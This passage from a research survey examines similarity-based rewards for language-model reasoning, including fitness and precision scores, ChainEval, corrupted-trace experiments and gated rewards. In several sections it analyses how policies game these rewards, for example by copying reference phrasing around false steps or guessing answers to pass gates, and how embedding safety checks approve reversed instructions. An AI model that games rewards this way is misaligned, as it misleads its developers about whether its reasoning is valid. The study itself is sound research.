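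The program first turns the policy's list into a process model, a diagram of which activities can follow which. If the policy returns to an earlier activity, the diagram contains a loop. The program then finds the route through the diagram that best matches the teacher's list. It charges 1 for each of the teacher's activities that the route lacks and 1 for each extra activity on the route. Fitness is

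fitness = 1 − cost / (cost if nothing matched)

Precision measures how closely the diagram limits activities to those in the teacher's list. If the diagram allows four activities at a point where the list has one, that point scores 1/4, and precision is the average over all points. The reward is the F1 score of fitness and precision, and training adds it to the rewards for the answer and the format.

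Suppose the teacher's list has six different activities and the policy's list leaves out two of them. The lists have 2 mismatches out of a possible 6 + 4 = 10, so fitness is 0.80. The diagram is a single line with one option at each point, so precision is 1 and the reward is 0.89. In such cases, fitness equals the F1 score computed from the longest common subsequence, here 2 × 4 / (6 + 4) = 0.80. Precision matters mainly when a policy repeats activities, because repeats can create loops in the diagram, which allow more continuations.

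The labels remove the wording of the steps, but also the difference between true and false ones. In the pens problem, the wrong copy involves the same activities as the reference, so it gets the same similarity reward as an exact copy. The different route also consists of three short calculations and would probably score just as high, which is an improvement on formulas that compare equations.

Lee and colleagues found that traces with right answers score higher than traces with wrong ones, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. They plot the gap but don't report averages, and its size can't be determined from the p-value alone. In a standard rank test with 100 traces of each kind, this p-value would mean that a trace with a right answer outscores one with a wrong answer in about 76 per cent of pairs. With 10,000 of each kind, the same p-value would require only 53 per cent.

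Errors can also cancel out and leave a right answer, which *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) calls a silent reasoning failure, so this gap is not quite one between valid and invalid reasoning. Differences in question difficulty can also widen the gap. On easy questions the policy is usually right and its trace is short and conventional, like the teacher's, so pooling easy and hard questions produces a correlation even if similarity has no link to correctness within any one question. Such a correlation would not help GRPO, which compares only rollouts for the same question.

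The headline training result is an 89.2 per cent relative gain in accuracy with GSPO, a variant of GRPO. The gain is from an average of 17.2 per cent on five mathematics tests to 32.5 per cent on seven. The team had set aside the two extra tests because models may have seen the problems before. On the same five tests, accuracy rose from 17.2 to 30.7 per cent, a relative gain of 78 per cent.

In longer runs on models that could already reason, the average score on those five tests rose from 40.8 to 52.2 per cent for the model with seven billion parameters, but only from 32.2 to 33.7 per cent for the one with 1.5 billion. The comparison uses other teams' models and includes no equally long run with GSPO alone, so it does not show how much of the gain came from TACReward.

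Lee and colleagues also tried weaker teachers. A small student averaged 16.5 per cent on the five tests when taught by DeepSeek-R1, which answered 94 per cent of the training questions correctly, and 13.6 per cent when taught by a 14-billion-parameter model that answered 68 per cent correctly. They conclude that the teacher's pattern of activities is useful even when its answer is wrong. This makes the method cheaper to use, but it suggests that the reward depends little on whether the teacher's reasoning is correct.

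One of the paper's examples shows how the score can rise without a closer match to the teacher. On a problem about a number game, a model trained without TACReward scored 0.32, with a fitness of 0.78 and a precision of 0.20. A model trained with it scored 0.60, with a fitness of 0.54 and a precision of 0.67. The second model's trace fitted the teacher's list less well but scored higher because the diagram allowed much less freedom.

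### FinChain

*FINCHAIN* (Xie, Orel and colleagues, 2025) introduces a set of finance problems whose intermediate results a program can check. Each problem comes from a template with Python code that fills in the numbers and computes every step. The set has 290 templates on 58 topics, such as compound interest. Experts found and corrected errors in 29 templates, so even references that a program computes need checking.

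The accompanying score, ChainEval, counts two steps as similar only if both their wording and their results agree:

step score = cosine of the two embeddings × result match

The result match is 1 if the two numbers are within 5 per cent of each other and 0 otherwise. The program aligns the steps by dynamic time warping (DTW) and converts the average distance between paired steps into a score between 0 and 1. That score makes up 90 per cent of ChainEval, and the correctness of the final answer makes up the other 10 per cent.

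Multiplying by the result match gives a score of zero to a step that has the reference's words but a clearly wrong number. This can reverse the ranking of two models. MetaMath, a model fine-tuned for mathematics, has a higher ROUGE-L score than Qwen-2.5 (21.1 against 15.3), but it gets only 24 per cent of the final answers right, compared with 65 per cent for Qwen-2.5. On ChainEval, MetaMath scores 7.9 and Qwen-2.5 scores 60.4.

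The 5 per cent tolerance lets some mistakes through. Xie and colleagues took it from auditing, where smaller deviations usually count as immaterial. In the pens problem, 23 is within 5 per cent of 22, so every result in the wrong copy counts as a match. The different route is valid, but it can score at most about 0.40 because it produces 9 and 18 on the way to 22, and neither matches a result in the reference.

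To test the score, financial experts rated the reasoning in 100 responses from 1 to 5. The responses came from five models answering 20 questions each. The table gives rank correlations with these ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Score | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|
| ChainEval | 0.655 |
| ChainEval without the final answer | 0.640 |
| Wording and results added together (85 and 15 per cent) | 0.592 |
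| ROUGE-2 | 0.469 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.434 |
| BERTScore (compares embeddings of tokens) | 0.287 |

ChainEval agrees with the experts considerably better than the wording measures do. It is less clear whether multiplying works better than adding. The added version does slightly better than the multiplied one on Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves and not just their order (0.515 against 0.492, both without the final answer). With 100 responses, the uncertainty range for the 0.655 correlation is roughly 0.52 to 0.76. The team also chose the weight for the final answer to maximize agreement with human ratings, so the result is somewhat optimistic.

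It is also hard to tell how far the experts judged the reasoning separately from the answer, because their ratings of the two had a rank correlation above 0.94. A score that checks numbers could therefore agree with their ratings of the reasoning largely because it detects right answers. The published comparison does not show how well final-answer correctness alone matches those ratings. The experts also saw the reference solution, which may have led them to prefer traces that resembled it.

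### Tests with inserted errors

Another approach is to insert a known error into a correct trace and see whether the score falls. *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) did this with 12 kinds of change. Some, such as removing, repeating, reordering or negating a step, applied to any trace. Four were for mathematics and replaced or shuffled the numbers or the operations.

They measured how well each score separated altered traces from intact ones, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). On competition mathematics, ROUGE-L reached only 0.16 and BERTScore 0.12 on the kind of change each detected best, while the team's own scores reached 0.94. However, these results came from comparing traces with the problem, not with a reference solution. When the team used references, at least one of the scores detected each kind of inserted error.

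That success is less impressive than it sounds, because the intact traces were the references themselves. They matched perfectly, so almost any change would lower the score, including a harmless change of wording. The test shows that the score falls when a trace is edited, but not that it can distinguish a false edit from a true paraphrase, which a reward has to do.

The table shows that comparison for the reference sentence "the infection caused a fever of 39 degrees". The ROUGE column gives the average of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L.

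| Version | True to the reference? | ROUGE | Jaccard on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the infection never caused a fever of 39 degrees" | No | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| "the infection caused a fever of 36 degrees" | No | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| "a fever of 39 degrees caused the infection" | No | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| "his temperature rose to 39 because of the infection" | Yes | 0.28 | 0.31 |

All three false sentences score far above the true one. SPEAR's anchors for science would catch the swapped cause and effect, because the anchor changes from "cause fever" to "cause infection", but they would miss the negation and the changed number. ChainEval's result match would catch only the changed number.

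Embeddings should handle paraphrase better, but they often miss small changes that reverse the meaning. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence stating that funding "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original. Negating one of the two sentences raised it to 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points to the usual definition of semantic similarity, which depends mainly on topic and leaves out negation.

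In the most careful test, *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) studied software that uses embeddings to check whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. People usually reverse an instruction's meaning by changing a word or two, but replace most of the words when they restate it. In Frias's texts, a typical reversal shared about 72 per cent of its words with the original, and a typical full restatement about 6 per cent. All nine embedding set-ups tested nearly always scored the reversals as closer to the original than the full restatements.

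Frias then compared reversals and restatements with equal word overlap. The two best set-ups now scored the faithful version higher in 79 to 90 per cent of pairs, while others did no better than chance. Some embeddings therefore reflect the reversal, but differences in wording usually outweigh it. This matters for a similarity reward because a group of rollouts may well contain both an incorrect near-copy of the reference and a correct solution worded differently.

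Frias also tested a safety check already in use. It approved all 56 rewrites that changed an instruction's meaning. One of these, with a cosine similarity of 0.96, changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug". The check had more trouble detecting changed quantities and weakened obligations, such as "should" for "must", than negation. The test used a small set of instructions, so the exact figures may not apply to reasoning traces.

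Scores can also miss errors that models make on their own. *Evaluating Spatiotemporal Consistency in Automatically Generated Sewing Instructions* (2025) compared several scores with the number of errors in generated instructions and found no significant correlation for BLEU or BERTScore. Models' own errors may also differ from those inserted for tests. Experts who examined 200 solutions to school arithmetic problems for Golovneva and colleagues found missing steps in 81 and arithmetic errors in only seven. Testing a score on solutions with changed numbers gives little evidence of how it treats missing steps.

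Language models used as judges have a different weakness. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) changed one number in correct mathematical reasoning, and three judges still accepted 92 to 98 per cent of the traces, as many as before the change. When the paper changed only the final answer, they accepted 18, 34 and 71 per cent. Two of the judges accepted more again when the wrong value was carried through the whole trace, so that the reasoning agreed with the answer. These judges mostly checked whether the reasoning and the answer matched. A similarity score would at least fall slightly after any of these changes, but researchers who validate one against such a judge could mistake agreement with the answer for valid reasoning.

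### Why the correlation may not survive training

Training shifts the policy towards high-scoring traces, including kinds that were too rare before training to affect the correlation between similarity scores and correct reasoning. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) notes, for example, that longer outputs tend to score better on overlap measures because they cover more of the reference. This bias may do little harm at normal lengths, but training can make outputs longer.

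Suppose a policy writes four kinds of trace. Most of its valid traces follow the reference and score 0.8 for similarity, while the rest reason differently and score 0.5. Nearly all its invalid traces are muddled and score 0.3. The other invalid traces, which make up one in 100 of all traces, repeat the reference's phrases around a false step and score 0.9.

Before training, valid traces have an average similarity of 0.70 and invalid ones 0.32. The correlation between similarity and validity is 0.83, higher than any correlation in the FinChain table. About 37 per cent of 100-trace samples would contain no near-copy with a false step.

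A simple model of training multiplies the share of each kind by a factor k for every 0.1 of similarity, then rescales the shares to add up to 100 per cent. A larger k stands for more training. The table gives rounded percentages.

| Kind of trace | Similarity | Before | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, follows the reference | 0.8 | 40 | 87 | 80 | 29 |
| Valid, own route | 0.5 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
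| Invalid, muddled | 0.3 | 39 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Invalid, reference's phrases | 0.9 | 1 | 4 | 20 | 71 |
| **All valid traces** | | **60** | **93** | **80** | **29** |
| **Average similarity** | | **0.55** | **0.77** | **0.82** | **0.87** |

At first, training replaces muddled traces with valid ones, as expected from the correlation. Once the muddled traces are gone, the main way to raise the score is to write more near-copies of the reference that contain a false step. The share of valid traces then falls while average similarity keeps rising. By the last column, valid traces score 0.8 and invalid ones 0.9, so the correlation has reversed.

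More training causes this decline only if the policy sometimes writes an invalid trace that outscores the valid ones, as the fourth kind does. Rewarding correct answers also helps when the mistake makes the answer wrong. The recall score for critiques described earlier failed in a similar way, since it agreed well with human labels until it was used as a training reward.

Researchers can look for such a reversal by checking the validity of the policy's traces at several points during training and comparing it with their scores. Lee and colleagues make a related comparison, plotting TACReward and answer accuracy, which both rise during training. But the policy was rewarded for both, so they could rise together whether or not its reasoning became more valid.

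## Experiments that train on wrong or scrambled reasoning

Similarity rewards have raised the share of correct answers by a few points, but a model can get better at answering without getting better at reasoning. To test how far answers can improve without better reasoning, several teams have trained models on examples with damaged reasoning, usually leaving the final answers correct. If models learn to answer from the logic of the reasoning traces, the damage should make them much worse at answering. It did in some experiments, but in others the models did as well as before or better. Nearly all of these teams fine-tuned models on the damaged traces rather than using a similarity reward, so their results are only indirect evidence about such rewards.

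### Mazes with another maze's reasoning

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The reasoning traces came from A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* keeps a list of cells it could visit next and always takes the one with the lowest value of

f = g + h

where g is the number of moves from the start and h is the number of rows plus columns between the cell and the goal. A cell five moves from the start, with the goal three rows and four columns away, has f = 5 + 7 = 12. The trace records each cell that A\* adds to the list and each cell it finishes with, and the path comes after the trace.

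A program can replay such a trace and check every operation. A trace is invalid if it enters a wall, jumps to a cell that isn't adjacent, or leads to a different path from the one the model then gives. One illegal operation makes the whole trace invalid, although a trace often runs to thousands of tokens.

The team then paired each training maze's correct path with the trace of a different maze. The table shows results on new mazes of the kind each model had trained on, before and after further training with GRPO. Loop-free mazes have only one direct route between two cells, while mazes with randomly placed walls can have many.

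| Training data | Correct paths (%) | Valid traces among these (%) | Correct paths after GRPO (%) | Valid traces among these (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free mazes, no traces | 10.0 | – | – | – |
| Loop-free mazes, own traces | 79.9 | 97.7 | 89.6 | 98.2 |
| Loop-free mazes, swapped traces | 83.3 | 0 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Random walls, own traces | 56.2 | 81.1 | 89.1 | 43.4 |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 89.1 | 0 | 98.5 | 0 |

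On loop-free mazes, the model trained on swapped traces did about as well as the model trained on valid traces, and far better than the model trained on paths alone. On mazes with random walls, it did 33 points better. It writes out a search of a different maze and then gives a correct path through the maze in the question.

Training on valid traces did not guarantee valid traces either. On mazes with random walls, 19 per cent of the correct paths came after an invalid trace. In a separate experiment, a model trained on shorter searches solved only 16.2 per cent of the mazes that needed the longest searches, and about half of those correct paths came with invalid traces.

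The GRPO results are the most relevant to reward training. For the model trained on valid traces of mazes with random walls, GRPO raised accuracy by 33 points but lowered validity. Out of every 100 mazes, the number with a correct path and a valid trace fell from about 46 to 39, while the number with a correct path and an invalid trace rose from about 11 to 50. GRPO does not always lower validity, which stayed at about 98 per cent on loop-free mazes.

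It is unclear why an unrelated trace helps. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) considers whether traces help because of the facts and intermediate results in the text, or because the extra tokens give the network more computation before it answers. It argues for the first explanation, which can't account for the maze result unless an unrelated search still teaches something general, such as which cells are neighbours. Valid traces may also have a drawback, because a model that relies on its search can be misled by mistakes that wouldn't affect a model that has learned to ignore it.

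Valmeekam and colleagues also mixed valid and swapped traces in different proportions. Accuracy fell when they swapped a small share of the traces and recovered as the share approached 100 per cent. They conclude that consistent traces matter more than correct ones. They found largely the same pattern when they fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter pretrained model, but the task was still a maze.

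### Numbers, keywords and the order of steps

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), who are not the team that developed SPEAR, used a much larger model and ordinary mathematics. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, a model that often reconsiders its approach partway through a problem, then repeated the training with altered traces. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

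| Training traces | Average accuracy (%) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 66.3 | – |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 | 3.2 |
| 50 per cent of digits randomized | 64.2 | 2.1 |
| 70 per cent of digits randomized | 62.0 | 4.3 |
| All digits randomized | 2.7 | 63.6 |
| All keywords such as "wait" removed | 63.0 | 3.3 |
| 33 per cent of steps shuffled | 62.3 | 4.0 |
| 67 per cent of steps shuffled | 57.2 | 9.1 |
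| All steps shuffled | 56.1 | 10.2 |
| All steps deleted | 49.5 | 16.8 |
| All steps replaced by steps from other traces | 44.5 | 21.8 |

The untrained model averaged 54.2 per cent (the paper prints 56.7, which is not the average of its four scores), so training on correct traces added 12 points. Most of that gain remained when the traces had wrong answers, missing keywords or mostly random digits, but hardly any remained when all the steps were shuffled. When the steps were replaced, the model scored lower than it had before training.

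Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace (how its steps build on, check and revise one another) matters and that the content of individual steps has little effect. Models trained on shuffled steps imitated this behaviour superficially. Over 92 per cent of their responses opened with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider.

The conclusion is easy to overstate. Shuffled steps no longer follow from earlier ones, so the experiment suggests that this part of validity matters a great deal for learning. The EMNLP 2025 conference version, *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, no longer has the subtitle "Structure, not content, is what matters!"

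The tolerance for random digits also has a simple statistical explanation. If a program replaces a fraction c of the digits with random ones from 0 to 9, the original digit still appears with probability

(1 − c) + c/10

At c = 0.7 the original digit appears with probability 0.37 and each of the other nine with probability 0.07. A model that learns these frequencies and writes the most probable digit will still write the original one, as long as it can work out what that was. At c = 1 every digit has a probability of 0.10 and there is nothing left to learn, which fits the collapse to 2.7 per cent. Random errors average out over thousands of examples, but a teacher that makes the same mistake every time gives the student a consistent pattern to learn. This result therefore offers little reassurance to a developer whose reference rationales contain such mistakes.

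Small differences in the table mean little, because one of the four tests has only 30 problems and another has only 40. Most of the 3.2 points lost when training with wrong answers comes from three problems on AIME 2024. Removing 20 per cent of the keywords even did slightly more harm than removing all of them.

The damage from replaced steps seems to contradict the maze experiment, in which unrelated traces did no harm. One difference is that a swapped maze trace is a coherent search, while the replaced steps came from many different solutions. The maze models also had no skills to lose when training began.

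The order of the lines matters much less once a trace is finished. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) reports that shuffling the lines of a completed trace lowered a model's accuracy in extracting the answer by less than half a point. A model writing a trace has to produce each result from what it has written so far, but a completed trace already contains the intermediate results, so a model can find them whatever order the lines are in.

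### Wrong answers and mostly sound steps

A trace with a wrong answer may contain only one mistake. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) gives the example of a long product in which neighbouring terms cancel. The trace gets the wrong answer because it starts the product at the wrong index, but it expands and cancels the terms correctly, so a student could still learn the method from it.

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on solutions to competition problems. Accuracy was 23 per cent after training on a larger model's solutions with correct answers, 19 per cent after training on its solutions with wrong answers, and 17 per cent after training on correct solutions written by people. The researchers attribute the low score for human solutions mainly to style, which is further from how Gemma would write. When the larger model paraphrased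 the human solutions, accuracy rose to 20 per cent.

They then had the larger model write thoroughly flawed solutions with invented formulas and false lemmas. Accuracy was 18 per cent when these made up a quarter of the training solutions, 14 per cent when they made up half, and 8 per cent when they made up all of them. The untrained model scored 12 per cent, so training only on these solutions made the model worse. Each score is the highest the model reached on the test during training, so all of them are somewhat optimistic.

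The final answer was a poor guide to the quality of these training solutions. The team read ten Gemma solutions with wrong answers and found that six had only minor problems. They also read ten with correct answers and found that four were fundamentally flawed.

One of the flawed solutions counts the possible programmes for a student who must choose four courses from English, algebra, geometry, history, art and Latin, including English and at least one mathematics course. It correctly counts three programmes with both mathematics courses. It then counts the same three again as "English, Algebra, and another math course", and a third time for geometry. The total of nine is correct only by chance, because the six repeated counts happen to equal the number of programmes the solution misses, those with only one mathematics course.

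### School mathematics that a program can check

The maze result only partly carried over to arithmetic. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the maze study, used artificial word problems for which a program can determine the quantities each step should use. The researchers trained models of 124 million parameters on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on problems with up to 23. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

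| Training trace | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10 per cent of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30 per cent of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The model trained on swapped traces reached 81.7 per cent accuracy, but a model trained without any traces did better. Most of the swapped model's correct answers came from short problems. On the hardest problems, it did little better than always answering 0, which is right about 15 per cent of the time because the problems use remainders after division by 23. Unrelated reasoning therefore gave no benefit here, whereas in the mazes it raised accuracy from 10 to 83 per cent.

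Partly scrambled traces did help. With the first 30 per cent of sentences scrambled, no trace passed the checker, yet accuracy at 15 operations was three times as high as without traces. The scrambled part keeps all its names and numbers, and the rest of the trace is intact. A network may be able to use tokens that a reader can't follow, as Levy and colleagues argue.

Even the model trained only on valid traces produced invalid ones on unfamiliar problems. Invalid traces accompanied 0.5 per cent of its correct answers on problems with 15 operations, 7.5 per cent at 20 and 31.6 per cent at 23. At 23 operations, about half of these invalid traces had no errors in form or arithmetic. Nearly all of those used the wrong quantity in some step, which a reader would notice only by comparing the step with the problem.

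Part of the 31.6 per cent may be luck. The model gave a correct answer with a valid trace on 1,626 of 4,096 problems. Answering 0 on the other 2,470 would have produced about 370 correct answers, or about half of the 750 it got on those problems. The checker also rejects a step that uses the wrong quantity, even when that quantity has the right value.

### Damaged examples followed by an outcome reward

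Most developers of similarity rewards also reward correct answers, so it matters how an outcome reward affects a model already trained on bad reasoning. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, inserted six kinds of realistic error, such as a wrong operator or a forgotten step, into solutions to school arithmetic problems and carried each error through to the end. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on 361 versions of the data and then applied GRPO with the original problems. They counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was correct.

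Fine-tuning on entirely corrupted examples lowered accuracy from 43.6 to 13.8 per cent on average. After GRPO, accuracy was about 60 per cent whether the fine-tuning examples had been correct or corrupted. Fine-tuning did the least damage when the examples had errors in the trace but ended with the correct answer, and the most when they had correct traces but wrong answers.

A model trained on eight made-up examples with false sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, scored 69.3 per cent after GRPO, compared with 35.0 per cent for GRPO alone. The examples seem to have helped mainly by teaching the model the layout of a response. Eight examples with true sums led to a lower score, 60.9 per cent, but the gap is probably due to variation between runs, since there is no obvious reason why false sums would teach more.

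Misra and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning supplies the form and reinforcement learning discovers the reasoning, but they measured the recovery by final answers and did not check whether the steps had become valid. That check is needed because, in the maze experiment, GRPO raised accuracy to 99.5 per cent in a model that never wrote a valid trace.

### Better answers with worse explanations

Reasoning can also get worse when nobody has corrupted the training data. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a stronger model's explanations for medical examination questions. They kept only explanations that ended in the correct answer, although the stronger model was given the answer before it wrote 4.3 per cent of them. Accuracy rose from 72.9 to 76.3 per cent on single attempts, and from 74.7 to 84.1 per cent by majority vote over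 64 attempts.

Another language model then judged each step separately, with instructions to ignore tone and fluency. The share of steps with a factual error rose from 30.6 to 50.3 per cent. Two clinical experts labelled 450 steps without knowing which model had written them, and each also found an increase, of about 13 percentage points. On questions the student answered correctly both before and after training, the error rate still rose from 22.1 to 37.5 per cent. In one such answer, the trained model confused the kidney's ability to dilute urine with its ability to concentrate it.

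The teacher's explanations had far fewer errors than the student's. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a capable student picks up the form of an expert explanation without the knowledge to support each claim, and that a multiple-choice answer is too short to reveal this gap. A weaker student, Mistral-7B, did improve its reasoning, apparently because it had more basic medicine to learn. The developers of the medical similarity rewards described earlier judged only final answers, so they could have missed similar errors in reasoning.

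Valid steps do not ensure correct answers either. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) fine-tuned small pretrained models on verified traces for question answering. On one dataset, a one-billion-parameter model produced a correct trace followed by a wrong answer in up to 51.8 per cent of cases.

An outcome reward can also miss differences in reasoning. *RightDiff* (2026) describes training models to compare two responses, with and without a reward for matching a reference's account of the differences. The outcome rewards were similar, but the explanations from models trained without the matching reward drifted away from the reference. This result doesn't show which explanations were valid, because the score measures only agreement with the reference.

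### Imitating a trace and being rewarded for resembling one

Fine-tuning on swapped traces makes a model write text unrelated to the question. A similarity reward can only reinforce traces that the policy already writes, and it compares them with a reference for the same question. If most references are valid, the reward may well favour valid reasoning. The corrupted-trace experiments therefore show what can happen under artificial conditions, mostly in small models, rather than what similarity training usually does.

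These experiments do, however, limit what a gain in accuracy can establish. SPEAR's similarity term raised Llama's score on MATH from 28.2 to 30.6 per cent. Suppose 80 per cent of the correct answers had valid traces before the term was added. If that share fell to 74 per cent, the model would solve only about as many problems by valid reasoning as before. The gain doesn't show whether the share fell or rose, and finding out would require checking the steps. Training a model to write its traces a certain way may also make them a weaker guide to how it reached its answers, because training can change what the model writes without changing the computation behind the answer in the same way.

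The closest experiment to a similarity reward is in *Shuffled OPSD* (Zheng and Dou, 2026). The student writes its own solution, and a frozen copy of the same model, which can see a worked example, gives feedback on every token. The example is normally a solution to the same problem. Replacing it with a solution to an unrelated problem changed average accuracy on three mathematics competitions by at most 0.55 points. Training with either kind of example raised average accuracy by between 2 and 3.5 points over the untrained model.

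The frozen copy is also given the problem and can partly solve it without the example, so its feedback does not measure similarity to the example. Still, the result shows that a gain from training with references need not come from the information they contain about the problem. None of the teams that developed similarity rewards reported the equivalent test, which would compare each trace with a reference for a different question. If accuracy rose as much with these mismatched references, the gain could not come from the reasoning in the matching references.

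## Rewards designed to credit substance over wording

Several teams have designed rewards that try to credit what a trace gets right, regardless of its wording. SPEAR's anchors, the knowledge-graph paths and Deng and colleagues' choice to score only actions were steps in this direction. More recent designs withhold the similarity reward from bad responses, compare results instead of text, extract key content from the reference, or train a network to recognise expert reasoning. Another approach scores a trace by how probable it makes the right answer, rather than by its text. Each design blocks at least one of the failures described earlier, but all can still reward invalid reasoning.

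### Rewarding resemblance only under a condition

In both *LongTraceRL* and the later knowledge-graph reward, gating withholds the reference-based reward from wrong answers. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists a similar method for programming, Posterior-GRPO, which bases the reward for reasoning on how the code executes.

A strict gate leaves a group of wrong answers without any signal. Dixit, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *ARCHER*, use a looser gate. They train small models to solve mathematics problems with a calculator. A program first converts the written solutions in GSM8K into lists of actions, such as "plan", "call the calculator" and "verify", and the policy learns the format by fine-tuning on these lists. In reinforcement learning, the reward is then

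reward = 2 × answer + tool score + 0.5 × process score + 0.25 × resemblance − length penalty

Resemblance measures how many of the reference's action types and operations the trace contains. It counts toward the reward only if the answer is correct or the tool score is above a threshold, so some wrong answers still receive credit for resemblance.

When a problem needs the calculator, the tool score gives 0.2 for using it, 0.2 for having a result after each call and 0.6 for results that agree with the calculator. Since the calculator supplies the results, any calculation that runs gets full marks, even an irrelevant one. In the pens problem, a policy that mixes up the quantities might calculate 2×4=8, 3×5=15 and 8+15=23. The arithmetic is right, so the tool score is 1 and the gate opens for a trace that solves the wrong problem. The weights limit the damage, because a correct answer is worth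 2 points and the other terms add up to at most 1.75 if the resemblance score can't exceed 1.

The table shows the ablations on one model, Falcon-H1R-7B.

| Training | Accuracy on GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 77.40 |
| Fine-tuning on action lists | 79.06 |
| Fine-tuning, then answer reward only | 82.35 |
| Fine-tuning, then full reward | 85.96 |
| Full reward without gating | 82.95 |
| Full reward without resemblance | 84.12 |
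| Full reward without process score | 82.18 |
| Full reward without tool score | 81.74 |

The run with a gated resemblance reward did best, followed by the run with no resemblance reward and then the run with an ungated one. This is what we would expect if an ungated reward credits wrong solutions that look right. But the ungated run trailed the run without resemblance by only about 15 problems out of 1,319, which chance could explain. The ungated run may also have dropped a second condition, which ties the tool score to whether the problem needs a calculator.

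The published scores raise a further doubt. Dixit and colleagues say each model gave one response per problem, so every score on MATH-500, which has 500 problems, should be a multiple of 0.2. But the paper gives scores such as 71.36 and 86.69. Most of the GSM8K accuracies in the table don't correspond to a whole number of correct answers either. The scores may be averages over several runs, but the paper describes them as direct results.

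The team also reports where traces first go wrong. For each of the three models analysed, the share of traces with no error equals the accuracy, so the team must have counted every trace with a correct answer as sound, including any that reached it through a false step. Resemblance is only weakly correlated with a correct answer, at 0.29. When a trace with a right answer is paired with one with a wrong answer, the first scores higher on resemblance about 63 per cent of the time. Dixit and colleagues caution that an orderly trace does not guarantee correctness.

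A gate that depends on the answer also can't stop a policy from reaching that answer by unsound methods. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that training on final answers encourages models to guess an answer and then check it, because this earns more reward than giving up and the reward doesn't distinguish it from a derivation. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) points out that guessing is easiest when there are few possible answers. If eight rollouts guess at random among four options, at least one will be right 90 per cent of the time. That rollout passes the gate, and any resemblance to the reference then adds to its reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that hacking persists even when developers supervise individual steps.

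### Matching the results of steps

*StructReward* (Li, Sun and Zhao, 2026) compares only the result of each step, so the explanation around it can take any form. The paper trains models to answer questions about diagrams and other images. The model must put a result in a box at every step. A program compares these results with those of one reference solution, after removing any reference steps that an existing dataset labels as wrong. Numbers match if they are within a tolerance, formulas match if they are equivalent, and short texts are compared after the program standardises their format. Matches must follow the reference's order, and each reference result counts only once, so the model can't get more reward by repeating a good step.

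The formulas are

step score = matched steps / steps in the policy's trace

reward = 0.10 × format + 0.25 × answer + 0.75 × answer × step score × (1 + 0.15 × consistency)

Consistency is 1 if the last step's result equals the stated answer. A wrong answer makes the last term zero. The table shows the reward for the pens problem, where the reference's results are 12, 10 and 22, assuming the tolerance is too small to accept 13 for 12.

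| Trace | Valid? | Step score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×3=12, 5×2=10, 12+10=22 (paraphrase) | Yes | 1.00 | 1.21 |
| 4+5=9, 2×9=18, 18+4=22 (different route) | Yes | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| 3×4=12, 2×5=10, 12+10=23 (wrong copy) | No | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| 3×4=13, 2×5=10, 12+10=22 | No | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| 3×5=12, 2×4=10, 12+10=22 | No | 1.00 | 1.21 |
| "The total is 22" | No working | 1.00 | 1.21 |

The paraphrase now gets full marks and the wrong copy gets almost nothing, whereas most of the formulas that compare wording score the wrong copy higher. A wrong intermediate result also lowers the reward, even if the final answer is right. But the program doesn't check how a step reaches its result, so the trace with two false multiplications also gets full marks.

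The last row shows a flaw in the step score, which divides by the number of steps the policy wrote. Li, Sun and Zhao note that irrelevant steps can't increase the reward, but a trace whose steps all match gets a step score of 1 no matter how many of the reference's steps it leaves out. An F1 score would penalize those omissions because it includes recall. The team doesn't report whether traces became shorter in training.

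The trace that takes a different route receives a lower reward than the one containing the error 3×4=13. Gating the reward on a correct final answer doesn't change this, because both traces reach the right answer. Li, Sun and Zhao acknowledge that a valid alternative can lose credit and caution that agreement with the reference does not prove that a trace is "uniquely correct or semantically faithful".

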